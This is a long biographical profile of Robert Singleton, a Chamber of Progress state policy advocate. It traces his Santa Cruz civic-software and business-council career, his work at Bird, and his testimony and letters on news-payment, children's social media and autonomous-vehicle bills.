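# Robert Singleton, Chamber of Progress policy director for California and the Western states: a professional biography

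## Chamber of Progress and how advocates work in Sacramento

Robert Singleton is an American policy advocate who has represented Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, before legislatures in California and other western states. He joined the association from the scooter company Bird. Before that, he was in Santa Cruz, where Santa Cruz Tech Beat reported his appointment as executive director of the county's Business Council. Most of the public record about him comes from his speaking for Chamber of Progress in hearings and in the press, including during its campaign against SB 1047, the 2024 California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models.

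A different Robert Singleton, an economist at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles, was one of the Freedom Riders who challenged segregated travel in the American South in 1961. The advocate was born about thirty years after the rides, since *Robert Singleton*, his candidate statement for the 2016 Santa Cruz City Council election, gave his age as 25. Searches by name alone can still mix up different people's records. Civic Intelligence's *Robert Singleton*, an index of American nonprofit tax filings, lists 51 returns from 12 organisations under the name, with a caveat that the entries may belong to several people. Two of those organisations, the Santa Cruz County Business Council and Chamber of Progress, fit the advocate's known career.

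### The association and its partners

Adam Kovacevich, the chief executive of Chamber of Progress, incorporated the group in November 2020 and announced it on 29 March 2021. According to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021), he had previously led Google's policy and external affairs team, headed government relations for Lime, a competitor of Bird, and worked for Democrats on Capitol Hill. He told Axios that the tech industry's "very long political honeymoon" had lasted almost to the end of the Obama years and that the mood had since turned against the industry. With Democrats in control of the White House and Congress in 2021, he wanted a group that could talk to them.

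Thirteen companies backed the launch: Amazon, Google, Facebook, Twitter, Automattic, Zillow, Doordash, Instacart, Uber, Lime, Getaround, Waymo and Wing. The last seven deliver goods or transport people, and states and cities write many of the rules for those businesses. Kovacevich complained in Brunswick Review's interview *Adam Kovacevich* that companies with a new service often have to seek approval "city by city or state by state". This partly explains why a group launched in Washington was soon writing to legislators in Sacramento, Lansing and Providence.

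Chamber of Progress calls itself "a center-left tech industry policy coalition". It supports self-driving cars, Section 230 (the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post) and a new legal category for gig workers. It opposes antitrust proposals that it thinks would break services people like. It also supports policies that have little to do with technology, such as universal health care, national family leave and higher taxes on companies and the richest Americans.

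Chamber of Progress' corporate partners pay for this work. The association states in a standing notice at the foot of its press releases, such as *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), that partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions". It adds that it does not speak for individual partner companies and keeps to its principles when they disagree. The same wording appears in its National Law Review contributor profile, *Chamber of Progress*.

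Critics quickly disputed this picture. On the day of the launch, The Washington Times (2021) quoted Sarah Miller, whose American Economic Liberties Project wants to break up the largest technology companies. She said the companies had "long co-opted social justice language to camouflage their intentions" and that this was another example. From the right, Mike Davis of the Internet Accountability Project called the association a "Big Tech front group" and urged Democrats to refuse to meet it. In April 2021, Mother Jones described the group's apparent strategy as backing parts of the Democratic agenda to ward off regulation. *Silicon Valley’s Not-So Subtle Influence Peddler Wants Attention* (2024), by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, described Kovacevich's career as that of a de facto lobbyist for technology companies, above all Google.

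Kovacevich answers this sort of charge by pointing to how he set up the association. MediaPost's *Google Veteran Launches Tech Policy Organization* reports that he repeated that the funders have no board seats and no vote, and said he wanted "a healthy debate about what it means to be progressive". He told Brunswick Review that several trade associations he had belonged to were run by representatives of their member companies, who vetoed one another until the association could say very little. He also argued that public interest groups on the left had come under pressure to refuse company money and oppose industry, which left a gap in the centre. He told companies they should be "70% thrilled" to have "an effective bulldog" and should put up with the other 30 per cent.

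That account supports the claim that no company dictates a position, but it is weaker evidence for the broader claim of independence. A partner without a vote can still stop paying, and the promise to leave companies 70 per cent thrilled shows that their satisfaction matters. Kovacevich also said that he looks for partners with either "a policy or political target on their back" or trouble getting into a market. These are companies that need something from lawmakers, and if he chooses funders that way, they will seldom have reason to veto a position.

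The association's positions fit this reading fairly well. Its support for higher corporate taxes departs from what most business groups say, but on bills that directly affect its partners' business, it tends to agree with them. Kovacevich (2024), in *$122 Thai delivery and $26 to-go coffees*, argued that new minimum pay rules in Seattle, New York and Minneapolis were hurting the delivery workers and drivers they were meant to help; the note under the article disclosed that Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Grubhub were partners. None of this proves bad faith, since a founder who sincerely thinks delivery apps are good for people would take the same view and attract the same sponsors. For reading Singleton's record, the useful part of the association's notice is its narrower point that the positions he presented were Chamber of Progress's. Attributing them to Google or Amazon would require separate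 evidence.

### What a state policy director does

On 27 April 2022, Chamber of Progress announced that it was adding state and local policy directors. The announcement appears in *Other Resources*, the association's running list of its letters, testimony and court briefs. The list includes letters on state bills from April 2021 onwards and gives a fair idea of the workload. In March 2022 alone, the association sent thirteen letters or pieces of testimony to legislators and governors in ten states. Four are dated 23 March: one to Minnesota about a bill on algorithms, one to Michigan about online marketplaces, and one each to Rhode Island and Louisiana about app stores.

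Much of the job is therefore reading, because legislatures introduce thousands of bills and keep amending them. A policy director has to find the few that affect the association's issues, follow each new version and decide with colleagues whether to support it, oppose it or ask for changes. The director then usually writes to the committee and attends the hearing. In California in the spring of 2022, the association testified against limits on the collection of biometric data (SB 1189) and against a bill on social media algorithms (AB 2408). Civil Beat Digital Democracy's *Chamber Of Progress* lists the association's testimony in Hawaii, which has covered ticket resale, automated vehicles and, in February 2026, a ban on surveillance pricing, the practice of setting prices from data about the individual customer.

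Directors also build coalitions, since a letter is harder to ignore when several groups sign it. The August 2024 letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047 had eight signers, including the Bay Area Council, NetChoice and the R Street Institute. The association released it before the Assembly had voted on the bill, so it put pressure on legislators as well as the governor. Directors talk to reporters and write opinion articles for the same purpose. This combination is common in advocacy work. The head of policy at the California Chamber of Commerce, for example, previously ran an AT&T team that combined legislative campaigns and media strategy across eight states, according to a biography at the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC).

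Spending is the hardest part of this work for outsiders to see. California requires organisations that lobby to report their total spending each quarter, but Ortiz and Johnson (2026) explained in *The data center backlash is here* that they need not break the total down by bill. So nobody can look up what a trade association spent to defeat one measure. Outsiders have to rely on letters and hearings, and the rules of hearings are easy to misread.

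### A committee hearing, step by step

A bill that begins in California's Senate goes through committees there and then in the Assembly before it can reach the governor. The hearings follow much the same order each time. *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), a transcript in CalMatters Digital Democracy's public database of legislative proceedings, records the hearing of 2 July 2024. The chair, Ash Kalra, opened by saying that each side could have two main witnesses, with about two minutes each, and that anyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position.

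The bill's author speaks first, so Senator Steven Glazer began by presenting SB 393, which concerned lawsuits that opponents bring under the state's environmental law to delay affordable housing. A court could already order such a plaintiff to post a bond of up to $500,000 if the suit was in bad faith, but the housing developer had to show that the plaintiff could afford it. Glazer wanted to require the plaintiff to prove hardship instead.

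His two main witnesses spoke next. Andrea Osgood of Eden Housing, a nonprofit developer, told the committee about a 130-unit project in Livermore that was still in court more than three years after the city council had approved it. The delays had forced Eden to give back a $68 million tax credit award. Marina Espinoza of the California Housing Consortium argued that such cases discourage other developers. Glazer also brought a land-use lawyer to answer technical questions, so the limit of two applies to witnesses who make the case, and an author can bring other experts as well.

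Kalra then asked who else was in support, and four people came to the microphone. Cassie Gilson gave her name, her firm and her client, the California Building Industry Association, and said "in support". A full statement of position like this takes a few seconds and contains no argument. When Kalra called for opponents, nobody came forward. If there had been any, two could have testified at length and the rest would have lined up to give brief statements like Gilson's.

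Committee members speak next. Assemblymember Eloise Gómez Reyes asked whether the bill covered only affordable housing, and Glazer said yes. She also said she had to support the bill because one of the witnesses was her former legislative director. The author then makes a closing remark, a member moves the bill, another seconds it, and the committee votes. At this hearing, too few members had arrived for a quorum, so Kalra heard the bill and postponed the vote.

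Speakers can say a little more than yes or no when they state a position, as they did on the next item, a Glazer bill on the inspector general of the Bay Area's BART rail system. BART's representative said the agency would support the bill if amended. Speakers for the Amalgamated Transit Union and SEIU California said they were dropping their opposition because Glazer had accepted the committee's amendments. The unions had plainly bargained with Glazer's office and the committee's staff beforehand, and spoke only to put the result on the record.

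### Reading an advocate's record

An entry in a list of hearings can thus represent two minutes of prepared argument or a single sentence. CalMatters Digital Democracy's *Robert Singleton* lists 14 "testimonies" for 2023 and 2024, including three on that same 2 July, without distinguishing between the two kinds. The running times beside the entries do not help to tell them apart. The 42 minutes listed for SB 1047 that day must be the length of the whole discussion, since each witness is limited to about two minutes.

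A main witness picks the arguments, or at least delivers them, and often has to defend them when members ask questions, so the transcript is good evidence of how that person made the case. A statement of position proves only that the organisation had taken a side by that date and had sent someone to say so. Fourteen such statements would show that the speaker was busy, but very little about the speaker's reasoning. In both roles the advocate speaks for an employer, so even eloquent testimony is weak evidence of private belief. As the BART bill shows, a short appearance may follow weeks of negotiation that no transcript records, so a one-sentence entry doesn't prove that the advocate did little on the bill.

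Chamber of Progress seldom appears at hearings alone. Its usual allies are the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which represents employers of all kinds; TechNet, a national network of technology executives; the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which led joint letters on California bills as recently as September 2026; and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which signed the SB 1047 veto letter. Their funders overlap. *The United States*, an account of technology lobbying published by the Dutch research centre SOMO, lists Amazon and Google among TechNet's members, and both were founding partners of Chamber of Progress. Two statements of opposition at a hearing may therefore come from groups funded by the same companies.

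## Santa Cruz and Bird: civic software, a council campaign and business advocacy

Singleton came to Santa Cruz as a college student and stayed to start a business, according to his 2016 candidate statement. He attended the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC). *Dawn of Civinomicon*, a November 2013 article in the local weekly Good Times, described him as a 23-year-old alumnus, and the weekly's *Civinomics Rising*, published the next month, said he was from Sonoma. His degree and the year he finished are not on record.

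### Civinomics

Singleton founded the software company Civinomics in 2011 with Manu Koenig, a Stanford graduate who had grown up in Santa Cruz County. Singleton was 20 or 21, so he may still have been a student. Koenig was chief executive. According to Santa Cruz Tech Beat, Singleton signed a 2014 article as "Founder and CMO"; CMO usually means chief marketing officer. Chris Neklason, co-founder of the local internet provider Cruzio, was one of the main investors, and Civinomics worked out of Cruzio's offices.

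The founders wanted to let people take part in local decisions without going to meetings. The platform opened on 11 April 2013, and Blum (2013) described its two parts the next day in *Civinomics launches platform for cooler, smarter conversations about hot button issues*. Anyone could start an online "workshop" on a local issue, and canvassers could survey people using an iPad, showing them plans or pictures while asking questions. One early poll found residents split over mandatory fees for plastic bags, though most thought the year-old bag ban had done some good.

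By the end of 2013 the site was something like a social network where members posted initiatives and voted on them. Signing up was free, and each initiative had to include a budget. Other members voted yes or no and argued in the comments, and the author could then revise the proposal. The initiatives with the most support rose to the top, where the founders hoped officials would see them. Koenig also planned a crowdfunding feature, in which enough yes votes would authorise city or county bonds to match what residents gave.

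The company demonstrated all this at Civinomicon, a three-day event at Cruzio in November 2013. More than 100 people came, including the mayor and three council members. Volunteers led discussions on subjects such as water and homelessness while participants typed their ideas into the site. On the last day, participants pitched proposals to the group. Politicians also had reason to like the idea. Zach Friend, a county supervisor, told the audience that 80 per cent of his email was negative, according to SLV News' *Civinomics* (2013).

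Donna Meyers, a water consultant who led the group on the county's water shortage, was less sure. She told Good Times that the subject was too complex for the group to get far towards solutions, and that some questions are better handled without wide public input. A proposal posted on the site soon afterwards partly supports her view. A local architect suggested $900,000 in rebates to fit 100 homes with equipment for collecting and reusing water. Bruce Daniels, a director of a nearby water district, replied that his district had offered rebates for reusing household water for three years and that only two customers a year had taken them up. The site was meant to attract comments like his, but a count of yes and no votes would not have revealed the problem. The budgets were also unreliable. One user admitted that he had made up the $10 million figure in his drug treatment proposal because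 he could not publish it on the site without a budget.

Few people voted, either. Membership passed 1,000 on 3 December 2013, but when Good Times published *Citizens 2.0* later that month, the most popular initiative, which would send social workers to homeless encampments, had only 61 votes. Koenig had predicted that once votes reached the thousands, local government "can't not look". It could easily ignore 61 votes from people who had chosen to join a website, in a county where about 132,000 people voted in 2016.

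Singleton blamed low participation on the way politics works. He told Good Times that people care about issues but hate a system in which nobody can offer an opinion "without someone viewing it through an ideological lens". Singleton, who later went to work for a technology industry advocacy group, took a similar view of the industry's troubles in Washington. In May 2014 Silicon Valley was spending more than ever on lobbying and had set up new advocacy groups, but it still was not getting its way in Congress. Hepler reported in *Public policy startup Civinomics wants to hack U.S. politics* (2014) that this did not surprise Singleton, who thought the deeper problem was systemic.

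Some residents suspected that Civinomics had a political agenda. Singleton replied that its role was "to be facilitators, not advocates", and that the company set the process while its members supplied the ideas. He was soon both facilitating and advocating. In June 2014 Civinomics opened a workshop for public comments on the county's draft Economic Vitality Strategy, and a week later Singleton published an article on why people should care about it. The Santa Cruz County Business Council, which lobbies for the county's larger employers, campaigned for the strategy to pass. In *Casey Beyer Hired as Business Council Executive*, Singleton (2015) listed that campaign among the council's successes and named himself as the policy analyst who had assisted its directors. Nothing suggests that he slanted the workshop, but a resident who commented there might reasonably have wanted to know about his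 other job.

Civinomics kept changing its product. In *What to Expect Next from Civinomics* (August 2015), Singleton admitted that few people had used an earlier tool for voting on council agendas and that setting it up each week had taken a great deal of time. The company was testing a replacement with the City of Austin, Texas. The new software turned a file exported from a council's records system into a web page where residents could discuss and vote on each agenda item.

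Automation could not make users behave better, though. "People are so vicious to each other online," Koenig told Lookout Santa Cruz (2020), adding that the founders had watched it get worse. Civinomics gradually became more of a polling firm, surveying residents for local governments. Koenig was its chief executive until 2018, according to Santa Cruz METRO's *Manu Koenig*, and won a seat on the county Board of Supervisors in 2020. It is not clear when the company stopped operating.

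### The 2016 council race

In September 2015 Singleton visited Victoria, British Columbia, on a Chamber of Commerce trip to compare the city with Santa Cruz. He went as a representative of the Santa Cruz business community, according to his *A New Model of Local Entrepreneurship* (2015). He admired Victoria's busy centre, which had shops at street level and several floors of apartments above. He also recognised problems that Santa Cruz shared: expensive housing, a vacancy rate of about 1 per cent, and residents who supported a general plan but then resisted the actual buildings.

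When he ran for Santa Cruz City Council the next year, housing was the first of his three issues. He wrote that single professionals were paying half their income for housing and service workers were having to live further and further from their jobs. On transportation, he wanted better cycling and walking routes between neighbourhoods. On public safety, he said everyone should feel safe in public and at home, and the city should take "a compassionate stance to help those in need". He gave his occupation as "Business Owner" and did not mention the Business Council, where he was then a policy analyst.

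Eleven candidates competed for four seats, and Singleton narrowly missed one. Sandy Brown overtook him as officials counted the mail-in ballots, according to *City Council Results Announced* (2016) in City on Hill Press, the UCSC student newspaper. Santa Cruz County's *Final Election Results* (2016) lists Brown fourth with 11,325 votes and Singleton sixth with 10,704, a gap of 621. Singleton received 10.76 per cent of all votes cast, but people could vote for more than one candidate, so the share of voters who chose him must have been much larger. This was a respectable result for a first-time candidate in his mid-twenties, and it left him well placed to keep working on the same issues from outside the council.

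### The Business Council

The Business Council's members in 2015 included the headset maker Plantronics, Dominican Hospital and the developer Barry Swenson Builder. Its director, Casey Beyer, left in April 2017 to run the Santa Cruz Area Chamber of Commerce, and Singleton became interim executive director. After a two-month search, the board gave him the permanent job. Santa Cruz Tech Beat's *Robert Singleton Hired as Business Council Director* (2017) announced the appointment on 16 June.

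The two published accounts of his service differ slightly. According to the 2017 announcement, he had been a policy analyst for three years before April 2017, which would make about seven years when he left in 2021. Santa Cruz Works' *The Santa Cruz County Business Council is Seeking a New Executive Director* (2021) gives the total as eight. Rounding may explain the difference, but he could have started in either 2013 or 2014.

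In June 2017 he was also government affairs director for the Santa Cruz County Association of Realtors, the estate agents' trade body, and a senior marketing strategist for Santa Cruz Fiber, Cruzio's new broadband service. He had left the Realtors post by the time TPG Online Daily published a short biography of him, some time after October 2017. He was also a board member of two local groups, Bike Santa Cruz County and New Way Homes, which invests in affordable housing. Cruzio had several ties to this part of his career. It employed him directly, its co-founder invested in his company, and its chief executive chaired the Business Council in 2015.

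The Business Council's best-known victory was Measure D, a county sales tax for transportation, which passed in November 2016 while Singleton was still an analyst. It needed two thirds of the vote and got 67.78 per cent, a margin of about 1,400 votes. Singleton later wrote that local businesses had given or helped to raise more than $300,000 for it. The margin was so narrow that this money may well have made the difference, but so may almost any other part of the campaign.

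A year later he was at the meeting where the city council approved the Downtown Plan. The plan extended the zone for taller buildings in the city centre, according to the City of Santa Cruz's *Downtown Recovery Plan Amendments* (2017). It also required new developments to give the public access to the San Lorenzo River and set rules against monolithic façades and too much shade on the streets, according to California Coastal Commission staff (2018). Height remained contentious when the city later drew up a separate plan to expand downtown. Early visions included towers of 15 and 17 storeys, but the limit was lowered to eight after persistent objections from residents, Lookout Santa Cruz reported.

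Singleton described the 2017 vote in *Robert Singleton invites tech companies to invest in community engagement*, a January 2018 article for Santa Cruz Tech Beat. His coalition of business leaders, housing advocates and young professionals had worked on the plan for years and attended many of its more than 20 public hearings. He was surprised to see someone from Looker, a data software company with offices downtown. Looker was struggling to keep employees because too few homes were available, even though those employees could outbid most people. Other local employers had long complained that their workers could not afford to live nearby, but technology companies had mostly stayed out of the housing debate and had done little for Measure D. "Participation matters," Singleton wrote, and he asked technology companies to join the Business Council and similar groups.

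This was partly a membership pitch, since the council depends on dues. It also marks a change from Civinomics, which he had started so that people could be heard without attending meetings. By 2018 he had seen a plan pass after his allies kept showing up for years, and he was telling companies to do the same. This approach favors employers, who can pay someone to attend 20 hearings when most residents cannot. In 2020, Koenig still compared relying on people who could attend a 9 a.m. Tuesday meeting to picking a jury that way.

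His hardest fight as director was over rent control. Measure M, on the city ballot in November 2018, would have rolled rents back to October 2017 levels and created an elected rent board, as Cavooris explained in *Argument for Measure M*. Landlords who moved back into their own property would have had to pay the tenant a relocation fee. The Business Council opposed both Measure M and Proposition 10, a state measure to let cities adopt stronger rent control. Singleton wrote that both "would have a detrimental impact on the supply of housing", in a letter quoted in No on Prop 10's *Santa Cruz County Business Council Announces Opposition to Proposition 10* (2018). Terrazas, Coonerty and colleagues objected in the official ballot argument, *Argument against Measure M*, that people who rented out their home temporarily would owe at least six months' rent to get it back, and in some cases might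 never get it back.

In Santa Cruz County's *Rebuttal to argument against Measure M*, supporters answered that the California Apartment Association and property firms from outside the county had paid for most of a campaign costing over half a million dollars. They also argued that renting families could not wait for future housing. Singleton's argument does not really answer that second point. Even if rent control discourages building, new homes take years to complete, and a tenant facing a steep rent increase needs the money now. His side also had a financial interest in the outcome, since the Business Council's members included a developer. Voters rejected both measures.

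The Business Council opposed some housing measures but supported others. Santa Cruz Works' list of its campaigns under Singleton includes a Measure H, probably the county affordable housing measure that failed on the same day as Measure M, and Student Housing West, a UCSC housing project. The university had a representative among the council's executive officers in 2021, so in supporting Student Housing West the council was again backing one of its own members.

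### Government partnerships at Bird

In March 2021, Singleton told the board that he was leaving for Bird, which rents out electric scooters through a phone app. He took a senior position in government partnerships, helping to oversee the Rockies and the Pacific Northwest. Riders leave the scooters on public pavements, so Bird usually needed a city's agreement before it could operate there.

In Astoria, Oregon, for example, the city's *City Council Journal of Proceedings* (2021) records a presentation that June by Mike Butler, one of Bird's city partnerships staff. Bird had already met city officials and picked possible parking spots. Butler explained the safety features and the training videos that new riders had to watch, then took questions. If the council was interested, city staff would negotiate an agreement and bring it back for a vote. Scooters were already legal in Astoria, so the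 council only had to decide whether Bird could keep them on the pavement.

The deputy police chief worried that people would ride without helmets, and councillors raised liability, the cost to the city and the extra work for its staff. Two members favoured a trial, two opposed it and one wanted to ask his constituents first, so they postponed the decision. Other cities in the region were easier to persuade. In Washington state, Everett's council unanimously approved a one-year contract for 75 to 300 scooters, according to The Daily Herald's *Electric scooters set to return to Everett as soon as May*. Battle Ground's council did the same for 75 scooters in July 2022, as Phiel reported in *Electric scooters landing in Battle Ground* (2022). Singleton's part in Bird's negotiations, in these cities or others, is not on record.

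## At Chamber of Progress: bills, hearings and the Western states

Singleton probably moved from Bird to Chamber of Progress between 2021 and 2023. The first year for which CalMatters Digital Democracy identifies him as an advocate in California is 2023. He may have been one of the state and local policy directors the association announced in April 2022.

By March 2024 Singleton was director of policy and public affairs for California and the US West, the title he used in *Testimony of Robert Singleton* (2024), which opposed a bill in Illinois. By October 2025 he was senior director for the US West, according to *The Case For, and Future of, Autonomous Vehicles*, the slides he presented to New Mexico legislators. The later title omits California, but the state is part of the West and he may well still have covered it. The New Mexico presentation is the latest record of him in the post. It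 is unclear whether he still holds it, or who now speaks for the association on California.

### Four sentences in two hours

The nine most recent entries on his CalMatters list date from 23 April to 2 July 2024. Two are for SB 1047, and the other seven cover payments to news publishers (AB 886), social media feeds for minors (SB 976), penalties for platforms that harm children (AB 3172), data on sexual orientation and gender identity (SB 957), ticket sellers (SB 785), airport security lanes (SB 1372) and insurance for people who rent out their own cars (AB 2743).

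At least four of the entries in the list of Singleton's testimony are single sentences, so the list may make his spring look busier than it was. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), the transcript for 25 June, records him stating a position on AB 886, AB 3172 and AB 2743. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) records him doing the same on SB 976 a week later. He spoke 40 words in total during the four discussions, which the list puts at two hours combined.

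Singleton supported only one of the four bills, AB 2743, which would have changed the insurance that companies such as Turo must provide when people rent out their cars through an app. He described Chamber of Progress as "strong supporters of peer to peer car sharing". This position is unsurprising because Getaround, a competitor of Turo, was one of the group's first corporate partners. Consumer lawyers objected that the bill set insurance levels without requiring any accident data. Turo's representative answered that the data did not exist, because insurers record that a driver was in someone else's car but not whether it came from an app, a rental company or a relative.

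Chamber of Progress had Todd O'Boyle, its senior director of technology policy, rather than Singleton, as a main witness on an AI bill at the 25 June hearing. Singleton's own reasoning on these subjects is easier to find in his writing.

### Payments for news

On 6 March 2024 he submitted written testimony in Illinois, outside his region, against SB 3591, a bill that would have required online platforms to pay publishers a monthly fee for linking to or showing their work. Opponents call this kind of fee a "link tax". The testimony is his fullest case against making platforms pay for news.

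Singleton said in his opening sentence that the bill did not direct money to local newsrooms, so national conservative outlets such as the Daily Caller and Newsmax could collect it too. He presumably led with this point because Democrats controlled the Illinois legislature. He then said that a federal version had stalled in Congress after opposition from a coalition that included research libraries and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). He also cited Canada, where Facebook had stopped carrying news after a similar law passed. A report published on the morning of his testimony found that the Canadian public broadcaster had lost 23 per cent of its internet traffic as a result.

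In the rest of his testimony, Singleton argued that platforms might share less news about health care, education and elections if they had to pay for links. The bill also barred platforms from retaliating against publishers that used their rights under it. He read this as forcing platforms to carry and pay for sites that spread misinformation, because a publisher could qualify fairly easily if it disclosed its owners. He also said hedge funds would have a new reason to buy struggling newspapers. He proposed finding out where money would help local news most and working with local people on how to provide it.

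Two of these objections are hard to reconcile, because if the bill forced platforms to carry news, they could not respond to the fee by dropping it. Singleton could reply that a platform might drop all news, as Facebook did in Canada, but then the misinformation sites would get nothing either. The Canadian figure also only partly helps his case, because it shows that publishers lose many readers when one company removes their links, and supporters of these bills regard that dependence as the problem.

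He also made a mistake about California, writing that legislators there had stopped AB 886, a "nearly identical" bill, "from further consideration altogether". The press release he cited announced an agreement to postpone the bill by making it a two-year bill. Less than four months later, he stated his association's opposition to it at a Senate hearing.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Journalism Preservation Act* (2024) describes AB 886 as giving publishers two ways to get compensation from very large platforms. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, the bill's author, said a platform could pay a set annual fee or go to arbitration and pay what a neutral party decided. Courthouse News' *Journalism preservation bill advances through California legislature* reported that the bill would cover platforms with net annual sales or a market value of $550 billion, or more than a billion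 monthly users. The bill still left the amount of the fee blank.

Publishers would share the money according to how many journalists they employed mainly to produce work for Californians. Newsrooms of six or more would have to spend 70 per cent of their share on journalism jobs. The formula addressed much of what Singleton had said in Illinois, since Newsmax would earn little if only those journalists counted. It did less to address hedge funds, which it would not have excluded. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who testified against the bill, said hedge funds controlled 18 of the state's 25 largest newspapers.

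Jarvis, who had written a paper on the bill for CalChamber, cited a Chamber of Progress estimate in his testimony to the committee of how many clicks publishers would lose if Meta, Facebook's owner, pulled news from its platforms in California. He added that three independent studies had found that Meta lost no traffic after removing news in Canada. He concluded that news had no value to Meta but that publishers benefited greatly from Meta's links.

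Martha Diaz Aszkenazy, who publishes a free bilingual weekly in the San Fernando Valley, disagreed, saying that platforms made money from reporting they did not pay for and that visits to her website had dropped dramatically since Google put AI into its search results. Google's Jaffer Zaidi replied that the company rarely showed advertising next to news searches and sent publishers free traffic. Jarvis's Canadian evidence does not settle this dispute because it concerns Meta, which can fill its feeds with other content, while a search engine has to return results when people search for news.

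Besides the technology groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the ACLU's California arm spoke against the bill, in the same line as Singleton. The committee still passed it 9 to 2 (Symon, 2024, *‘Journalism Usage Fee’ Bill Passes Senate Judiciary Committee*). The News/Media Alliance's *Statement* then welcomed its passage through the Senate Appropriations Committee. Wicks dropped the bill in August 2024, when Google and the state agreed to put money into a fund for newsrooms instead. The fund was closer to what the opponents had wanted, including Singleton, who had asked Illinois to support local news directly.

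### Children on social media

SB 976, by Senator Nancy Skinner, would require social media companies to show posts to users under 18 in chronological order, instead of in a feed selected by an algorithm, unless a parent chose otherwise. Companies could not send minors notifications during school hours or between midnight and 6 a.m. on school days, and minors' accounts would be private. Minors could still search for anything and follow anyone.

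Singleton told the committee that Chamber of Progress was "also respectfully opposed". Dylan Hoffman of TechNet explained the industry's objections. He said that people share 95 million posts on Instagram every day and that an algorithm organizes them. It can detect when a child is looking at posts that glorify eating disorders, hide those posts and recommend healthier ones. He said a chronological feed cannot do this and favors accounts that post constantly. He also argued that the First Amendment protects choosing what to display as a form of speech, citing a Supreme Court decision from the previous day.

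Assemblymember Chris Ward then asked Skinner what evidence she had that chronological feeds would be better for mental health. She answered that children would be choosing what they saw, and that companies sell more advertising when they keep people looking at the screen. Her answer plausibly explains why a feed might be hard to put down, but it was not the evidence Ward had asked for. Hoffman's eating disorder example was not conclusive either. Anthony Lew, from the attorney general's office, said the bill left platforms free to moderate content, so they could presumably still remove the worst posts. Governor Newsom signed SB 976 in September 2024.

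Under AB 3172, by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, a social media company that failed to take ordinary care and harmed a child would have to pay damages set in law. Nichole Rocha, speaking for the bill, said that families could already sue, but that the losses they could prove were too small to change the behaviour of some of the world's most profitable companies.

Jason Schmelzer of TechNet replied that the penalties were so broad that they would cover a child who tripped on a tour of a company's headquarters. He said that narrowing them to content would bring them into conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230's protection for websites. Rocha had already tried to answer this, saying that the bill was aimed at business decisions such as endless scrolling and notifications, and that courts would go on dismissing claims about other people's posts. Lowenthal said a public prosecutor who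 brought a case over the child's fall would have "a very short career". Eight senators voted for the bill and none against, but it did not become law.

Singleton again stated only his association's opposition, while Hoffman and Schmelzer made their own arguments. In 2024, Chamber of Progress told Arizona's governor that the requirements of another social media bill, HB 2586, would put the privacy of all Arizonans at risk.

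### Autonomous vehicles and the cities

He had much more to say about self-driving cars. On 1 March 2024 he signed a Chamber of Progress (2024) letter opposing SB 915, Senator Dave Cortese's bill, which would have let California cities restrict and tax the vehicles. Chamber of Progress argued that state and federal agencies already regulated them and had the technical expertise, while cities lacked both the expertise and the money.

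The letter's most distinctive passage compared autonomous vehicles to housing. It said that every coastal jurisdiction in California had missed its state housing targets for more than 20 years because residents who agreed that homes were needed wanted them built somewhere else, and that cities would treat autonomous vehicles the same way. Singleton's years in Santa Cruz and at Bird probably influenced the comparison. It is inexact, because blocking an apartment building pushes the need for housing on to neighbouring cities, while keeping out robotaxis mostly affects trips within the city itself.

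Singleton also argued in the letter that cities had failed on road safety, because traffic deaths in California rose by 22 per cent between 2019 and 2022 even though 19 cities had adopted plans to eliminate them. This figure covers the whole state, so it does not show how those 19 cities did. Earlier in the letter, he noted that deaths rose by 17.5 per cent across the country between 2019 and 2021. The state and federal agencies he wanted to leave in charge were also responsible for road safety during that increase.

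His main evidence that the vehicles were safer was "a recently published study" of driverless taxis in three cities, which found 57 per cent fewer crashes reported to police and 85 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. The footnote links to Waymo's blog. Waymo was one of the association's first corporate partners, and he should have mentioned in the text of the letter that the company had published the result. Waymo's role would not make the result wrong, but legislators might have wanted to ask how it had chosen the human drivers for comparison.

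The Senate Transportation Committee passed SB 915, although three senators worried that it would replace state rules with a patchwork of local ones, according to Chamber of Progress' *Bill passes committee but lawmakers raise concerns*. Cortese later withdrew the bill. Chamber of Progress' release on the withdrawal, *Sen. Cortese shelves SB 915 following vocal opposition*, quoted Ruth Whittaker, the association's director of civic innovation policy; the earlier release had quoted Kovacevich. Singleton can take credit for the letter, but neither release mentions him, and there is no sign that he led the campaign.

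The same announcement cited the association's own research, which estimated that deploying autonomous vehicles throughout California could prevent more than 1,300 deaths in three years. Singleton's letter cited 2,061 deaths in the state in the first half of 2023. At that rate, roughly 12,400 people would die over three years, so the association's estimate amounted to a reduction of about a tenth. The letter also attributed at least 90 per cent of crashes to human error, which might have led a reader to expect a far larger reduction.

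### The presentation in New Mexico

By October 2025 Singleton had better evidence. The Waymo study behind the 2024 letter covered about 7 million miles, while the slides he brought to New Mexico cited more than 96 million as of June 2025, presumably also Waymo's count. That is enough to learn a good deal about injuries but still not much about deaths, since Americans drive almost 100 million miles for each road death.

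Singleton opened the presentation by saying that more than 40,000 people had died on American roads in 2024, a figure he attributed to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. About five more would die during the hour-long meeting, he said. Nearly 30 per cent of the 2024 deaths involved drunk driving, which the slides called "entirely preventable with AVs". This is true in principle, because a drunk passenger is not driving, but it depends on people choosing the driverless car. In most places where one is available, people have long been able to call an Uber instead of driving drunk.

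Singleton then cited an independent analysis of 45 Waymo crashes reported to NHTSA between mid-February and mid-August, which found that humans were at fault in 41. This is encouraging, since a typical driver would be to blame for far more than four in 45. However, the analysis measures who caused the crashes, not how often they happened. A car that brakes abruptly could often be hit from behind without being at fault. Crashes per mile are better evidence, but Singleton relied on Waymo for those figures.

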